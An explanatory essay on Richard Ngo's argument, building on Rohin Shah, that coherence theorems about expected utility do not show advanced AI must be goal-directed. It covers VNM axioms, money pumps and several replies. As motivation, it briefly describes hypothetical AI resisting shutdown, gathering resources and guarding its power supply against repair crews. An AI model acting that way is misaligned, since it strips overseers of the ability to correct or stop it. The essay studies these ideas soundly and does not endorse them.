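# Richard Ngo's case against inferring goal-directed AI from coherence theorems

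## The argument from coherence theorems to goal-directed AI, and Shah's objection

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their users and designers intend. Much of the field's worry is about goal-directed systems, which behave as if they were aiming at certain outcomes across many situations. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might resist being switched off or gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

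A popular argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed relied on several theorems connecting sensible choice with the maximisation of expected utility. Some people took these theorems to show that a sufficiently intelligent machine must pursue goals. In February 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the field, that the theorems do not show this, because their notion of coherence does not carry over to the observed behaviour of real agents. Ngo was building on an objection that another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, had raised a few months earlier.

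### Expected utility and the VNM theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility theory as a theory of how people should make decisions when the results of their acts are uncertain. An outcome can be anything the agent might end up with, such as a fruit, a sum of money, or a whole state of the world. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

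Suppose an agent has to choose between a sure outcome with utility 6 and a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 10 and 0. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the sure outcome. It would switch to the gamble if the chance of the better outcome rose above 60%.

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions, now known as the VNM axioms:

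- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is and for any p above zero.

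An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Doubling every utility in the example and adding 3 changes the expected utilities of the sure outcome and the coin flip from 6 and 5 to 15 and 13, so the agent still prefers the sure outcome.

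The continuity axiom makes it possible to assign each outcome a number, its utility. If the best outcome has utility 10 and the worst has 0, then an outcome has utility 6 if the agent would be as happy with it as with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Utilities summarise preferences the agent already has. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything, and it puts no limit on which outcomes the agent may like.

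### What incoherence costs

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that breaking them can lose you money. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, which violates transitivity. The trader has an apple and will pay one cent to swap any fruit for one they prefer. You offer a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana. The trader pays each time, so each round leaves them with the same apple and three cents less, and a hundred rounds cost them three dollars.

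This is a money pump. The trader has followed a dominated strategy, one to which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Here the alternative was to refuse every trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, tells the same story with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and notes that it assumes the agent would rather have more money than less. (Readers who balk at that can let the penny stand for wasted time.)

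Violations of independence can also cost money, though it is less obvious how. In Yudkowsky's adaptation of an experiment known as the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most subjects in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can hold both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

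Yudkowsky turns the contradiction into a loss by adding a switch. A coin flip decides whether you get nothing or get to play, and the switch decides whether you play for the certain $1 million (A) or the 90% chance of $5 million (B). The switch starts at A. Before the flip, A gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives you a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands in your favour, you now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

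A coherence theorem is supposed to generalise from cases like these. According to the version in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an agent must be following dominated strategies if its behaviour can't be viewed as fitting a consistent preference ordering. In *there are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that the usual theorems establish this.

### Yudkowsky's argument about advanced AI

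Yudkowsky's essay, written for the explanatory website Arbital, explains why someone would use expected utility to think about machines. Another Arbital page, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, gives the fuller argument.

The argument begins with the link between incoherence and waste. An agent with circular preferences over cities will pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for one to San Jose and $50 for one back to Berkeley, ending up where it started with $150 less.

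The next premise is that strong and general optimisation removes waste of this kind. The agent may notice the loss and modify itself, or its programmers may notice first, since they don't want to pay for the taxis. A reinforcement learner, which is trained through rewards, would get more reward for staying put. None of this requires knowing the theorems, only that the lost $150 matters to the agent or its programmers, or lowers the reward in training.

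Perfect coherence is still infeasible because checking every possible combination of choices takes too much computation, so Yudkowsky argues for apparent coherence instead. If a lapse is simple enough for humans to predict, a much more capable agent can find and fix it with little computation. Humans should therefore not expect to predict any specific large mistake that the agent will make. The final step, described on the page as implicit, is that if people cannot predict any particular lapse, they should reason about the agent as though it were coherent.

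Yudkowsky hedges this heavily. He allows that some incoherence might do the agent no harm, in which case nothing would remove it. There might also be an undiscovered way of making decisions that is better than expected utility. Or someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power and preventing it from improving itself. The page also warns that coherence should not be a "load bearing premise" of a safe development method without further safeguards. In a footnote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes the demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics, for the real case.

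The essay also clarifies what "coherent" means with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If nobody could rearrange Robert's spending to save more lives, then, leaving aside options too large for the budget, Robert must be acting as if a life had one consistent price. Robert need not have this price in mind. If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 a life, rejects every option above $600,000 and meets none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe the behaviour equally well. The example assumes that Robert wants to save lives, and Yudkowsky says outright that logic alone cannot prove this.

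These two texts conclude that advanced agents will look to us, at least approximately, like expected utility maximisers. It is a further claim that such maximisers are goal-directed in the sense that makes people worry about AI. Shah spelled out the longer argument in a comment on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021): we will have superintelligent agents; they will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the VNM axioms; therefore we can model them as expected utility maximisers; therefore they will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals and kill us all. Shah reported often hearing arguments that amounted to this. He attacks the last inference.

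### Any policy maximises some utility function

Shah published the objection in a late 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah accepts that a much smarter agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, but objects that every other agent does too.

Call the record of everything an agent has observed and done so far its history, and call the rule that gives its action after every possible history its policy. Now pick any policy at all and define a utility function to match:

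U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and no agent can collect more.

A small case shows how little this asks of the policy. A machine moves three times, left (L) or right (R), and nothing else happens in its world, so its history is just the list of moves so far. A policy has to cover seven histories. Here is an arbitrary one: L at the start; R after L; R after R; L after LL; L after LR; R after RL; L after RR. These are the scores for all eight ways the three moves can go:

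| Moves | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LLL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| LRR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| RRL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LLR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RLR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RRR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RLL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy produces LRL, the only sequence that scores 3. There are 128 possible policies, since each of the seven histories offers two options, and the same method gives each policy a utility function for which it is optimal.

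The recipe can fail if an action can end the episode early. Suppose the policy moves left on the first step, and this switches the machine off. Following the policy then gives a total utility of 1. Moving right first and following the policy for the rest of the run gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy is no longer optimal for the utility function that was meant to fit it. We can fix this by assigning 0 utility to every step after the first departure from the policy. Moving right at the start then gives 0 in total, while moving left still gives 1. In general, an agent that first departs from the policy at step k gets k − 1, while one that follows it at that step gets at least k.

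Shah acknowledged that the idea was not new. A version of it appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes training a model of what users want and using that model to reward an AI agent. There H is the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and the agent receives reward if and only if its history belongs to H. The paper uses this construction to prove that a reward function for aligned behaviour exists, provided that H is not empty. The same construction would produce a reward function for any other behaviour.

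Shah argues that the VNM theorem still has content, because the construction assumes that we know the agent's policy in full and that each action has one certain result. Without lotteries, most of the axioms don't apply, and the only remaining requirement is that preferences over outcomes be transitive. An observer who sees the agent bring about one history instead of others can always meet that requirement by ranking that history above the rest.

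What the theorem rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are trajectories, complete ways the world could unfold, it rules out almost no observed behaviour. Even the fruit trader, who accepts every one-cent swap around the circle and loses three cents each round, maximises a utility function that gives the highest utility to following that policy. The trades look foolish only if we assume that the trader cares about the fruit and money in hand and not about the sequence of swaps. If outcomes are world-states, snapshots of the world at one instant, the theorem rules out more, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences take that form, and points out that snapshots leave out some of what people care about. Ngo's two definitions of coherence start from these two options.

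### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. By the construction above, it maximises expected utility, but nobody would say that it has goals. So a system that we can model as an expected utility maximiser need not be goal-directed. Shah also describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a table filled in at random. You can't money-pump any of them, and it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean, since they don't seem to want anything.

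The example relies on intuition, because Shah had no formal definition of goal-directed behaviour. Saying that the robot's goal is to twitch leads to wrong predictions. A clever machine with the goal of twitching as much as possible would guard its power supply and might well resist repair crews. A random number generator attached to some motors does neither, and when it breaks it stops. A utility function fits this second machine if it assigns the highest utility to breaking at that moment, but since we can construct such a function for any behaviour, it doesn't help us predict what the machine will do.

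Shah also answers the worry that the robot is too stupid to matter in an argument about superintelligence. He says a system could in principle have an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of results, and still twitch because the model has no influence on its actions. I find it hard to fault the logic, but such a system would be very different from any machine that somebody would pay for.

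Shah agrees that no one would build such a machine, but this is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from the machine's intelligence or from any theorem.

The familiar warnings about expected utility maximisers have the same gap. Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives", a standard source for instrumental convergence, assumes that an AI has goals and derives utility maximisation from that assumption. Another warning, that a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe, doesn't hold for every utility function. Shah gives the example of a function that assigns each history a 1 or a 0, and wrongly assigns a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe. This slight error is almost harmless. The warning applies when the error concerns some high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and utility functions built around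 such concepts are a small and special group.

Shah does expect one kind of maximiser to be goal-directed most of the time, namely a system that contains an explicit utility function and works to maximise its expected value. A utility function has to be fairly simple for someone to write it into a machine, and simple ones seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### What Shah did not deny

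Shah's post distinguishes two reasons to expect goal-directed AI. The first is that we can infer goals from intelligence alone, and the second is that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. Shah argues only against the first. He left the second open and discussed it in a separate post.

Many readers missed the distinction, probably in part because the title originally said "do not imply". That wording survives in the title of a December 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goals. The title now says "do not entail", the wording Rob Bensinger suggested in the discussion under Grace's post because "imply" in everyday speech tends to mean "make likely", and Shah was talking about logical consequence.

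In the same discussion, Shah thought it reasonable, on balance, to assume that a superintelligent system would care about things, but thought this depended on how people built it. Shah doubted that a superintelligent expert system would care about things, or that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, clearly did. Shah also accepted that an agent with weak goals may have reason to become more consistent in pursuing them, but did not know how strong that effect is. Shah singled out the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals, as relatively weak.

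## Ngo's argument that observed behaviour cannot be incoherent

Richard Ngo worked at the AI lab DeepMind before starting a PhD, which he left in 2021 to research AI governance at OpenAI, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his 2019 post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, he concludes that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complex than Shah suggested. Shah had shown that the VNM theorem rules out almost no observed behaviour if outcomes are trajectories, and had left world-states as the more promising option. Ngo argues that defining outcomes as world-states doesn't support Yudkowsky's prediction either.

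Ngo published the first version of the post on a personal blog on 11 February 2019. He later noted there that he was no longer confident its two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the general argument. The heavily revised version on the Alignment Forum gives a fuller argument for the same conclusion.

### Hypothetical preferences and observed behaviour

The VNM axioms are about an agent's preferences at a single moment. The theorem applies to the answers the fruit trader would give to a questionnaire covering every possible pair of lotteries, all answered at once. The choices are hypothetical, and the questionnaire states the exact odds of every lottery. The theorem does not cover what the trader should prefer after receiving a fruit, when preferences can reasonably change. For example, someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about other cash prizes.

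Yudkowsky predicts that people watching a highly optimised agent should not be able to foresee any particular lapse in its behaviour. They see a sequence of actions, each taken in a new situation by an agent that has to estimate the probabilities. Ngo says that VNM coherence is not well defined for this kind of evidence, so a rigorous version of the prediction needs a new definition of coherence.

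One critic complained that Ngo had overlooked the difference between assuming probabilities and deriving them. The VNM theorem assumes known odds, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for example, derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The criticism is fair, but Savage's theorem also starts from a complete set of hypothetical preferences, so the rest of the gap remains.

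### Two definitions of coherence over time

To bring in time, Ngo uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which takes it to a new state, possibly with some randomness. An MDP normally also gives a reward at each step, but Ngo leaves the rewards out. Each state is a snapshot of the whole universe. The agent's preferences could then take two forms:

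- Preferences over states: an outcome is a world-state, and a new one occurs at every step. How much the agent likes a state does not depend on what happened before it.
- Preferences over trajectories: an outcome is a complete trajectory, and only one ever occurs. What the agent wants next can depend in any way on what has already happened.

The blog version gave the first definition a more technical form. It required a utility function that satisfies the Bellman equations, which say that the value of being in a state is the state's own utility plus the expected value of what follows if the agent acts as well as possible:

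V(s) = u(s) + expected V(next state) under the best action.

Behaviour was coherent if the agent had always chosen the action with the highest expected value for some such function. The revised text starts from preferences instead.

Yudkowsky's taxi example shows the difference between the two definitions. In Ngo's version, the $50 trips run from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. Suppose the agent could have stayed put at any point, and let F, J and B be the values, in dollars, that it places on being in the three cities. If its preferences are over states, the three trips require:

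- J − 50 ≥ F
- B − 50 ≥ J
- F − 50 ≥ B

Adding these inequalities gives F + J + B − 150 ≥ F + J + B, which is impossible, so the agent is incoherent. But if its preferences are over trajectories, it may like going round in circles. An agent that values the loop at $200 and staying home at $0 gains $50 by paying $150 for the loop.

### Over trajectories, nothing counts as incoherent

Yudkowsky presents the taxi loop as a clear case of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he can't have had preferences over trajectories in mind. Ngo also objects more generally to defining coherence in terms of such preferences. We only observe an agent for a limited number of steps, and by Shah's construction, some set of preferences always makes the trajectory that occurred the best one. Ngo calls this decisive against using the definition to predict how agents will appear.

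*A confusion about preference orderings* points out that the usual arguments for coherence also stop making sense if preferences range over the entire history of the universe. These arguments include money pumps and diachronic Dutch books, which are series of bets over time that add up to a guaranteed loss. The post treats this as a reason to reject preferences over whole histories. But Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over states, and he thinks trajectories are the more plausible model of what humans care about.

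The objection about trajectories applies to a record of what an agent did. A critic of Shah's post argued that the objection is weaker if we also know what the agent would have done in other situations, and Shah agreed that the description "expected utility maximiser" is not vacuous in that case.

Suppose a robot can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach room A or room B from either. You watch it come in at the front and go to A, which fits a robot that prefers A. Then you restart it at the side door and it goes to B. If all it cares about is the room it ends up in, we can work out what each possible policy requires:

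| From the front door | From the side door | Required utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | u(A) ≥ u(B) |
| B | B | u(B) ≥ u(A) |
| A | B | u(A) = u(B) |
| B | A | u(A) = u(B) |

The robot you tested is in the third row, so it can be a maximiser only if it has no preference about which room it reaches. You could not have learned this by watching a single run.

johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proves a general version. The agent always knows which state it is in, every action has one certain result, and only the final state has any value. The proof works backwards from the end: the value of an earlier state equals the value of the best state the agent can reach from it. If the policy picks A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time step, A and B must be equally valuable. So must the final states that the policy goes on to reach from them. If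 ties like this connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent to everything. An example is a policy that always stays where it is, although it could move to any other state. Wherever it starts, it turns down all the alternatives, so every state would have to be the best one.

In johnswentworth's view, people who object that anything can be a utility maximiser have usually misunderstood coherence, which is about maximising utility over some specific thing. (johnswentworth exempts Shah, who knew the claim was misleading in isolation.) This view is right as far as it goes, but somebody still has to choose the specific thing. If the robot cares about its route, "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different outcomes, and the third row of the table is not a problem. Shah's construction covers complete policies, including what the agent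 would do in situations that never arise. We therefore learn something from testing the robot at the side door only if we assume that different routes can lead to the same outcome.

Shah also doubted that the concession changed much. We could learn a lot about a particular AI system's counterfactual behaviour and then judge how coherent the system is. But Shah was attacking an argument that assumes only that the AI is intelligent, and that assumption gives us no counterfactual choices to examine.

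### Over states, reasonable goals count as incoherent

Preferences over states rule out the taxi loop, but they also rule out goals that seem sensible. One example is wanting to write a book that will find at least one reader in every year of the coming millennium. The state of the world at any one moment can't settle whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

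Ngo thinks such goals are common. People who care about keeping promises or acting virtuously care about what they do along the way, and almost everyone reasons like this some of the time. Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of limited services also relies on bounding the time and resources each service uses, and snapshots can't express those bounds.

A physicist might object that the laws of physics are reversible, so the present state of the universe does contain its whole past. Ngo sets this aside because our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level details. If we counted those details, states would have all the same problems as trajectories.

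A commenter replied that the further off an agent's goals are, the more its actions are just means to an end, and the more it should look as if it cares about states. Ngo answered that this would also be true if "states" were stretches of time. Another commenter argued that what an AI cares about probably falls somewhere between single states and arbitrary trajectories, since arbitrary trajectories would allow AIs that are visibly stupid. Their best guess was that the VNM theorem would still have worrying implications for such an AI. A reply in the thread called this suggestive but said nobody had shown that the theorem has important implications where its assumptions fail.

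The blog version also objected that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and an agent might change its own because of blackmail or brain damage. The revised text drops this objection. Ngo did not press it, since an agent that is good at getting what it wants has a strong reason to keep its utility function. A commenter thought the objection was wrong, because an agent that foresees a change in its goals can make a deal with its future self and pursue a mixture of both sets of goals from the start. If you want an orchard today and know that you will want a tennis court on the same land next year, planting half the land is better than planting all of it and then cutting the trees down. Ngo had not considered this and said he would need to think about it. The deal only works if the agent foresees the change and can bind itself, so it doesn't help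 with an unexpected brain injury.

### Over states, incoherence can still be explained away

Even if we accept the restriction to states, Ngo finds three ways to make any observed behaviour coherent.

An agent that is indifferent between two options can pick either without being irrational. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every VNM axiom, so it can do anything and still be coherent. The taxi passenger, for example, is coherent if it cares about neither the cities nor the money. Ngo doesn't expect superintelligent systems to be like this, and suggests that we could exclude preferences with too much indifference, but then someone has to decide how much to allow.

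A commenter pointed out that if you draw a reward function at random from any continuous distribution, the probability that two trajectories tie for best from some state is zero, just as two random numbers between 0 and 1 have no chance of being exactly equal. This makes it less arbitrary to exclude indifference, although the commenter agreed that some subjectivity remains and that the other problems are untouched. But people don't draw AI systems at random. *One path to coherence* describes an ideal predictor as utterly indifferent to world-states, because its utility function covers only its own outputs, given its inputs. Such a predictor could forecast someone losing money without preferring that they keep it.

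The second problem Ngo raises is that real agents act on beliefs that may be wrong. We can't deduce those beliefs from behaviour, and in general we can't read them off an agent's internal workings either. On the best definition Ngo can find, an agent is coherent if there are some initial beliefs and some coherent preferences that would make each of its actions look best to it, assuming it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For any limited number of actions, some strange set of initial beliefs will make the agent count as coherent.

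The taxi loop is easy to explain this way. Suppose the passenger thinks that someone is giving away a $1,000 prize, and initially believes that it is in San Jose with probability 90%, in Berkeley with probability 9%, back in San Francisco with probability 0.9%, and nowhere with probability 0.1%. Each trip costs $50, and the first has an expected prize of $900. When the passenger finds no prize in San Jose, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Berkeley from 9% to 90%, so the second trip is just as attractive. The same happens with San Francisco after the passenger finds nothing in Berkeley. The passenger ends up $150 poorer, although each trip was rational given the passenger's beliefs at the time.

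We could insist on reasonable initial beliefs, but Ngo says there is no consensus on what that means. The toy theorem doesn't help, since johnswentworth says that uncertainty about the current state completely destroys the proof. But an explanation can be possible and still be unlikely. The passenger initially gave three disappointments in a row a 1 in 1,000 chance. If it continued for ten laps with the same pattern of beliefs, it would have had to start by giving its actual experience a 1 in 10³⁰ chance, and at some point a faulty passenger is the better explanation.

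Grace makes a similar reply to the general argument. The fact that we can always rationalise behaviour means only that coherence never reduces a behaviour's probability to zero, "which is hardly saying anything". Behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can describe it that way, since coherence also concerns the agent's internal preferences. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks incoherent agents can't exist. It is less useful for Yudkowsky's prediction about how agents will appear, because we would need a way to identify an agent's preferences other than watching what it does.

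The third problem is that the agent never returns to exactly the same state. The passenger who gets back to San Francisco is older and perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. If this new state is F′, the last inequality becomes F′ − 50 ≥ B, and the three together require only that F′ be worth at least $150 more than F, which is not a contradiction. The same applies to any series of choices, so no series can reveal incoherent preferences over exact states.

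We normally ignore such details. If you refuse an ice-cream and then accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherence, although the second offer leads to a different state, in which you have an ice-cream and remember turning one down. But the theorems don't specify which details to ignore, and some small ones matter, since a few bits of information picked up on a detour can be very valuable. Changes in the agent matter as well. *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives the example of wanting food before lunch but not after it, which nobody finds inconsistent.

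A commenter on the toy theorem made the same point. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet, each path is the only way to reach its endpoint and therefore the best, so the theorem rules out no behaviour. The commenter considered this an irrelevant technicality because, in practice, different paths do lead to the same place as far as anyone can measure. For example, if you care about what a ledger says on 1 January 2050, you can do whatever you like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it.

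### Goal-directedness as a replacement

The claim that optimised agents will appear coherent now has to be limited to outcomes sorted by the features that humans consider important, which leaves out goals that extend over time. It also has to assume that the agent has reasonable initial beliefs and isn't indifferent between too many options. Ngo argues that the standard arguments no longer apply to this qualified claim, because they are mathematical and the qualifications depend on vague concepts. He recommends replacing formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour with Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and doesn't exclude any of the goals that people actually have.

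Another commenter thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. The commenter argued that we obviously don't expect a superintelligent AI to waste money on taxis in a way that humans can predict, whether or not anyone can formalise that expectation. The reply was that whether behaviour is stupid depends on the agent's goals, and that violating the VNM axioms might be the best strategy for an agent that follows moral rules.

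Ngo's final inference is too strong, however. Once someone has chosen a set of outcomes, the mathematics applies to it exactly, even if the choice was a matter of judgement. For example, a robot that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door can't be maximising a utility function that prefers one room to the other. Wei Dai builds on this in his reply to Ngo by choosing outcomes according to what optimisation processes care about. Ngo does show that the choice of outcomes has to come from outside the theorem, so no theorem can show that intelligent agents will look coherent unless we also assume something about what they care about.

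Later work mostly supports Ngo's view that goal-directedness is subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Tests of behaviour depend on how the researcher formalises goals and agents, and tests of a system's internals depend on how the researcher interprets its internal states. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a formal measure, MEG, and proves that it has several desirable properties. But MEG measures goal-directedness relative to a known utility function, a class of candidate functions or a set of variables, which someone has to choose first. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to find out whether they contain mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal or merely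 appear to have a goal. Like restarting the robot at the side door, this gives us evidence that we couldn't get from observation alone.

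## Whether training and selection rescue the argument

If the theorems don't settle which differences between outcomes count, something else has to. In Yudkowsky's argument, the process that produces the AI could do this. Programmers, training algorithms and market competition all tend to remove behaviour that wastes something they favour. The best replies to Shah and Ngo build on this idea, but it needs an assumption about what the process favours.

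### Outcomes that somebody cares about

In a 2019 comment on Ngo's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, suggested treating groups of trajectories as outcomes, instead of single world-states or complete trajectories. Two trajectories belong to the same group if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Dai believed that decision theorists often use such coarse outcomes already. Unlike world-states, these outcomes can depend on history, so they can represent the preference of the author who wants a reader in every year of the millennium.

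The machine that moves left or right three times shows what this achieves. Suppose all its steps are the same length, and the only thing anybody cares about is which side of its starting point it finishes on. The eight possible sequences then form two groups:

| Outcome | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Finishes on the right | RRR, RRL, RLR, LRR |
| Finishes on the left | LLL, LLR, LRL, RLL |

Shah's construction gave LRL a higher utility than every other sequence. This is impossible under Dai's grouping, which requires LRL to have the same utility as LLL, LLR and RLL. Dai makes the same point about a robot that twitches in some random pattern. Nobody cares whether it follows exactly that pattern or a slightly different one, so no utility function over these outcomes can rank that exact pattern above all others.

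This rules out less than it seems to, because LRL still maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to finishing on the left and 0 to finishing on the right. Each of the other sequences is also optimal for a machine that prefers the side it finishes on. Watching only one run therefore still can't show that this machine is incoherent.

If you know an agent's whole policy, you can narrow down which preferences it could be maximising. In Shah's example, the agent moves left, right, left (LRL) and finishes on the left. But if its first move is forced to be right, it produces RRL and finishes on the right, although RLL would have taken it to the left. So it can be a maximiser only if it values finishing on the left and finishing on the right equally.

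Of the machine's 128 possible policies, 96 fit only indifference between finishing on the left and finishing on the right. To fit a preference for the right, a policy must move right after L, after LR and after RL, because a left move at any of those points makes the right-hand side unreachable. It can do anything after the other four histories, so 2⁴ = 16 policies fit this preference. Another 16 fit a preference for the left.

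But a constant utility function, which gives both outcomes the same value, makes all 128 policies optimal, so the claim again rules out none of them. Ngo raised this problem of indifference, and Dai's grouping doesn't remove it. The grouping identifies which differences matter to some optimisation process, but the machine itself might be indifferent to all of them.

To exclude indifference, we need the other half of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the makers correct the machine when it does something they count as a loss. If they want it to finish on the right and can test it after every history, they will find fault with 112 of the 128 policies, including the 16 that pursue the left perfectly coherently. The makers push the machine towards the result they want, and the machine becomes coherent as a side effect. If they only run the machine from the start, 64 policies will pass, and most of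 those would fail if tested after other histories.

Ngo replied to Dai by quoting Shah's remark that what people would bother to build is an empirical matter, and added that coherence arguments don't help much once we rely on facts like that. Dai answered that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" still had a reasonable reading that escaped Shah's criticism. The count above supports both of them, because Dai's version excludes some policies but does so through an assumption about what the makers want.

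### What Yudkowsky meant by "highly optimised"

Dai was also unsure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw. Yudkowsky did not think it impossible to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, was trying to work out how to build one.

Shah thought the intended conclusion was that any intelligent agent maximises expected utility. If so, the only way to influence a superintelligent AI would be through its utility function, and researchers could discard every approach to alignment that doesn't affect it. Shah treated the claim that utility maximisers are goal-directed as a separate one, true by default but not required by the mathematics. MIRI's work on corrigibility is consistent with this reading, since MIRI looked for a utility function that would avoid the default. Shah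 objected that the claim about intelligent agents is true but vacuous.

Dai objected that Yudkowsky had explicitly denied this claim. In Yudkowsky's terms, an agent can be cognitively powerful without being highly optimised. The exception for fixed algorithms run on enormous computing power is an example. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky gave only a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival would have been under strong, general optimisation pressure.

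Shah partly conceded but was still willing to bet at even odds on the original interpretation. Shah didn't understand the 75% figure and would have said at least 95%, because nobody finds a powerful agent by accident. The exception also puzzled Shah, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's for finding shortest paths, are often highly optimised already. Shah added that the mistaken inference was worth correcting whether or not Yudkowsky had made it.

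A later reviewer of Shah's post offered another reading, in which Yudkowsky claimed only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility. The reviewer thought this claim was correct but of little use without further constraints on the utility function.

Dai seems to be right about the text, since Yudkowsky lists the exceptions. But the argument then depends on what the optimisation is for. Dijkstra's algorithm has been heavily optimised to find short paths quickly, and it doesn't try to acquire computing power.

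### Grace's force towards goal-directedness

Grace's 2021 essay is about what is likely, where Shah's was about what follows logically. Grace describes three ways in which incoherence could create pressure for change:

- The agent may have a reason to reform its own preferences.
- The people or selection procedures that produce the agent may have a reason to make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

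None of these requires anyone to know of the theorems. Grace examines self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar, but admits she hasn't thought them through.

In the essay, Alex is a creature that twitches on the ground. An observer can always say that Alex wants exactly those twitches. But if Alex actually has conflicting urges, notices the conflict and can do something about it, Alex will change, and the twitching will probably change too.

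Assistant-Bot is a more realistic case. It buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for a membership whose morning classes you can't attend, so you have lost a dollar a week and your daytime access for nothing. The bot might just like agreeing to offers, in which case its choices are consistent. But if it wants you to have both a good membership and money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change by its own standards.

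Grace recognises that "preferences" inside a machine might sound mysterious, so she compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying sitting there. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, their partner wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

To connect coherence to goal-directedness, Grace offers what she calls initially plausible hypotheses. She suggests that a creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will more likely settle on about twelve than start to value one exact sequence of trades, or riding dolphins. It would end up much as it was, but less wasteful. She also suggests that waste makes an agent less effective at moving the world in any direction. For example, a company that keeps rotating through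 three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its effort undoing earlier work. Grace concludes that coherence usually makes an agent more goal-directed, and that few processes of reform would end with a twitching robot.

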